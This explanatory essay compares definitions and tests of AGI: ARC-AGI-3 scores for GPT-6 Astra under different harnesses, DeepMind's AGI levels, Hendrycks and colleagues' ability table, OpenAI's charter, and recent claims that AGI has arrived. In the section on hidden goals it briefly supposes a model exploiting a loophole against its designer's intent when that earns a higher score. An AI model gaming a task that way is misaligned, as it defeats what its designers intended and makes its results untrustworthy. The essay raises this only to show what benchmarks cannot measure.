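| Setup | What the model keeps between requests | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider adapter | Its reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It described the games to itself as logical rules in a shorthand it invented.

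OpenAI advertised the higher score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the difference came from the harness, the software around the model. The harness does account for the 37-point gap between the two scores, but even the lower score, 62.7%, was a large improvement over the models tested in spring, which had all scored below 1% in ARC Prize's official runs.

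Which score is fairer depends on what counts as the agent. A model that keeps its reasoning follows a different policy from one that loses it, so both scores can be right. The higher score seems more appropriate for a comparison with people, since human players remember their reasoning between moves. The objection to special software is stronger when people have designed it around the games. With a harness built at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another.

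*ARC-AGI-3* takes that jump as evidence that models can read the screen well enough and that their difficulty lies elsewhere. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that the results depend on perception, not planning. If so, some low scores resemble the elephants' failures with sticks, and reflect how the task was presented to the model more than how well it reasons.

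### What finding a hidden goal tests

*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it measures, and describes it as identifying desirable future states without instructions, guided partly by the agent's own drive. Its games measure a narrower ability, which is to discover what counts as winning after being instructed to win. A designer has written a win condition for each level, and the level ends only when the player meets it. A player that set itself a different goal, such as arranging the coloured squares in a symmetrical pattern, would score zero.

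This is still harder than pursuing a stated goal, because the player has to choose actions that distinguish between possible goals. Suppose a level ends when a block reaches a red square beside the right-hand wall. The goal might be to reach the square or to reach the wall. If the square is somewhere else on the next level, a good player will try one and, if the level doesn't end, try the other. The CoinRun agent faced the same ambiguity, but its training had stopped before the coin moved, so it couldn't learn from its mistake.

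The hidden goals are also ones that people tend to guess. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", but they sent a game back for changes if fewer than two people out of ten could finish it. A high score therefore shows skill at working out what a human designer had in mind. This skill would help a machine follow vague instructions, but a high score doesn't show that the machine would respect the designer's intention if a loophole earned a higher score. Tests of cheating rates are meant to measure whether it would.

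### Levels, checklists and paid work

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. Their scheme rates how many kinds of task a system can do separately from how well it does them. The lowest level, "emerging", means about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" mean at least as good as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the emerging level.

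The tasks are non-physical ones that people value, including learning new skills, but Morris and colleagues did not settle on a list. A system could be an expert at law and translation but a beginner at planning a journey, so its overall level would depend on how many tasks of each kind the tester included.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. The abilities are taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis of human tests.

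| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
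| Total | 27% | 57% |

Much stronger models have since replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-5. The comparison is still informative because GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities, so its overall score would be at least as high however the abilities were weighted.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. They also chose to leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and they say their score doesn't directly predict automation. The human abilities they include are drawn from factor analysis, which finds abilities in which people differ, so it could miss one that nearly every adult has to the same degree and a machine lacks.

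OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Employers and customers in effect choose the tasks by paying for them, so childcare counts when someone is paid to do it but not when parents look after their own children. The word "most" is also ambiguous, because work can be measured by hours or by pay. A system that could do the jobs that take up 60% of working hours but earn only 40% of wages would pass on the first measure and fail on the second. ARC Prize considers this definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because skill at particular jobs depends heavily on prior knowledge and training.

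| Definition | Which tasks count | Who chose them | What the system must aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, as tested by ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | The foundation's designers, after trials with the public | An unstated win condition, in few actions |
| Google DeepMind's levels | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Whoever draws up the test | Results better than a given share of skilled adults |
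| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten human abilities | Psychologists, then Hendrycks and colleagues | Correct answers, in some cases quickly |
| OpenAI's charter | Most paid work | Employers and customers | Whatever the buyer wants |

### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, reject all of these definitions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human intelligence is not general either, and that people don't notice because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, seems good at chess because other people are bad at it, but good chess programs beat him easily.

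They want a goal for AI research to be feasible, consistent and measurable. They argue that a definition covering every computable task is not feasible, because the no free lunch theorem says no single method is best for every problem. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the energy for each one falls towards zero. They consider a definition based on what humans can do inconsistent, because it isn't general.

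The theorem is a weak objection to Legg and Hutter because they don't weight all problems equally. Their score also ranks agents without setting a level they must reach, so an agent can rank high without doing well everywhere. The argument from energy depends on each task needing its own share of energy, but learning to read helps with thousands of tasks at once. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share a common structure, but warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete.

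They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at folding proteins than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts internally. This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because if a single model beat every specialist, one could always say it had specialised internally.

As a replacement they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could adapt to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns. As they note, this is close to Chollet's definition, but it omits the word "general" and doesn't use human performance as the benchmark.

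The proposal still needs a weight for each task. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and Japanese in ten hours, and another does the reverse. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much each task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside human reach only if they have "utility", to exclude infinitely many useless ones, but they don't define utility and call its exact definition largely separate from their argument. This seems doubtful, because the definition of utility determines which of these tasks count.

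Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had answered an earlier version of the argument in December 2025. He said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

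Both claims can be true, because Hassabis describes what a brain could learn if it had no limits, and Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it can do given the limits it has. Their fraction is also less damaging than it sounds. With only ten on-off switches and one lamp, there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible rules for when the lamp should light, a number with 309 digits. No person or machine could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules, and hardly anyone would want to. Counting problems this way treats them all as equally important, which is the assumption behind the no free lunch theorem.

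### Simplicity and missing data

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight instead of weighting all environments equally. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to this in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, first written in 2025. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Machine learning separately justifies simple hypotheses by how well a method's predictions carry over to new data, but that justification doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

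The charge of vagueness doesn't quite apply to Legg and Hutter's definition, because Kolmogorov complexity (K) is exactly defined once someone has chosen a reference machine. The second charge is more serious, because Occam's razor may be a good rule for a learner to follow without being a fact about the world.

Dominitz and Manski think intelligence should include handling questions that more data of the same kind can't answer. One of their examples is missing answers in surveys. The US government's household employment survey had a response rate of 67.1% in July 2025. Suppose 60% of those who responded had a job. The share of the whole sample with a job could then be anywhere from about 40%, if none of the others had one, to about 73%, if all of them did. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

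Choosing one figure within the range requires an assumption, such as that people who don't respond resemble those who do. For decisions under this kind of uncertainty, Dominitz and Manski recommend first discarding any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Several reasonable actions usually remain, and Dominitz and Manski say there is no single optimal way to choose among them. A measure that gives full marks to only one of these actions assumes something the evidence doesn't support.

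### One intelligence or several

Some of these disputes reflect different ideas of what intelligence is. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a spectrum between two views. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity measurable in any system. Pluralists think it is many capacities, each tied to its surroundings, and that no common scale can rank them.

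Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route, in different ways. A pluralist answers that the "same problem" exists only in the mind of the person comparing them.

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists and pluralists interpret the same evidence differently. When larger models improve at many tasks, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist sees better results on particular benchmarks. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 can be read in the same two ways. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tests like Chollet's may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

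Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They cite Legg and Hutter's weighted sum as an example of realist thinking because it assumes that different environments are comparable. But realism needs more than a formula, since one can add up scores for a practical purpose without believing that the total measures a natural quantity, just as a shop can total the prices of bread and soap.

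### New formal definitions

Other researchers still look for a single definition. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to produce further examples of a concept after being given some. A set of judges gives each example a number between 0 and 1, and a scoring rule such as the average combines each judge's numbers into one score for the original examples and one for the new ones. The system is "ε-intelligent" for that concept if the two scores differ by no more than ε for every judge. Suppose the judge with the largest difference gives genuine Studio Ghibli drawings an average of 0.90 and a model's imitations 0.84. The model passes if ε is 0.1 and fails if it is 0.05.

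Ng treats Legg and Hutter's measure as a special case of this definition, in which the concept is behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Learning efficiency, which is central for Chollet, becomes a separate quality. Ng's definition seems too broad as it stands, because a photocopier would pass perfectly by making exact copies, which get the same scores as the originals. A tester also has to choose the concept and the judges, and Ng expects people to choose concepts that meet their needs.

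Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six kinds of definition and prefers those based on prediction. He finds that they don't explain how predictions help an agent, so he defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Adding benefit makes the definition depend on an objective, because what counts as a benefit depends on what the agent or its judge wants. For example, if two investors predict a flood equally well, and one profits from it while the other spends everything to warn the town, which of them benefited more depends on whether the goal is to make money or to protect the town.

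Chen's method is as useful as his answer. He judges definitions by much the same criteria as Wang, which come from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that a proposed definition of an inexact word can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. He concluded that scholars who disagreed about "probability" were often using the word to mean two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run.

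### "AGI has arrived"

After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A week after the release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

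The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, from Turing's imitation game to Steve Wozniak's challenge of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society found evidence of ability in several areas, but nobody had tested Astra in others. Astra's scores were also uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A more capable internal model had produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Astra only formalised and verified the proof, which is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together rather than of Astra's ability alone.

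The society concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists, and noted that ARC Prize itself cautions against treating a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. In the spring, Chollet had said that rapid gains on the test would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. His claim is compatible with ARC Prize's caution. The same article mentions that Huang had recently declared AGI already here. The best models were still scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at the time, so his view can't have depended on this test.

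Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced the arrival of AGI even earlier, in 2023, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, because language models could already do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser points out that generality is separate from level of skill, so the first large language models could be general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before it became fashionable, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, finds that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster.

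In November 2026, experts told the magazine Undark that "intelligence" was a poor fit for the question.

### Facts, words and weights

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Tests could largely settle whether Astra can do most paid work, once someone had decided what "most" means. OpenAI has a test of professional tasks, GDPval, but reported no result on it for Astra, according to an EconoTimes article of October 2026.

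Agüera y Arcas and Bach mainly disagree about words. They could agree on how much text a model was trained on and what it could do afterwards, yet Agüera y Arcas would call it general because of the range of its abilities, and Bach would object to how much text it took to produce them. Following Carnap, one could give the two qualities different names, such as breadth and efficiency, and report both. Chollet's formula combines them, which is convenient for ranking systems, but a low score doesn't show whether a system lacks breadth or efficiency.

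Different names would not settle disagreements about how much each ability should count. Two employers could accept Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities and every score in the table, use every word in the same way, and still judge GPT-5 differently because they need different abilities. One needs only knowledge, writing, mathematics and reasoning, for which GPT-5 scored 36 out of 40 points (90%), and would call the model nearly human. The other needs only the remaining six abilities, for which it scored 21 out of 60 points (35%), and would not hire it.
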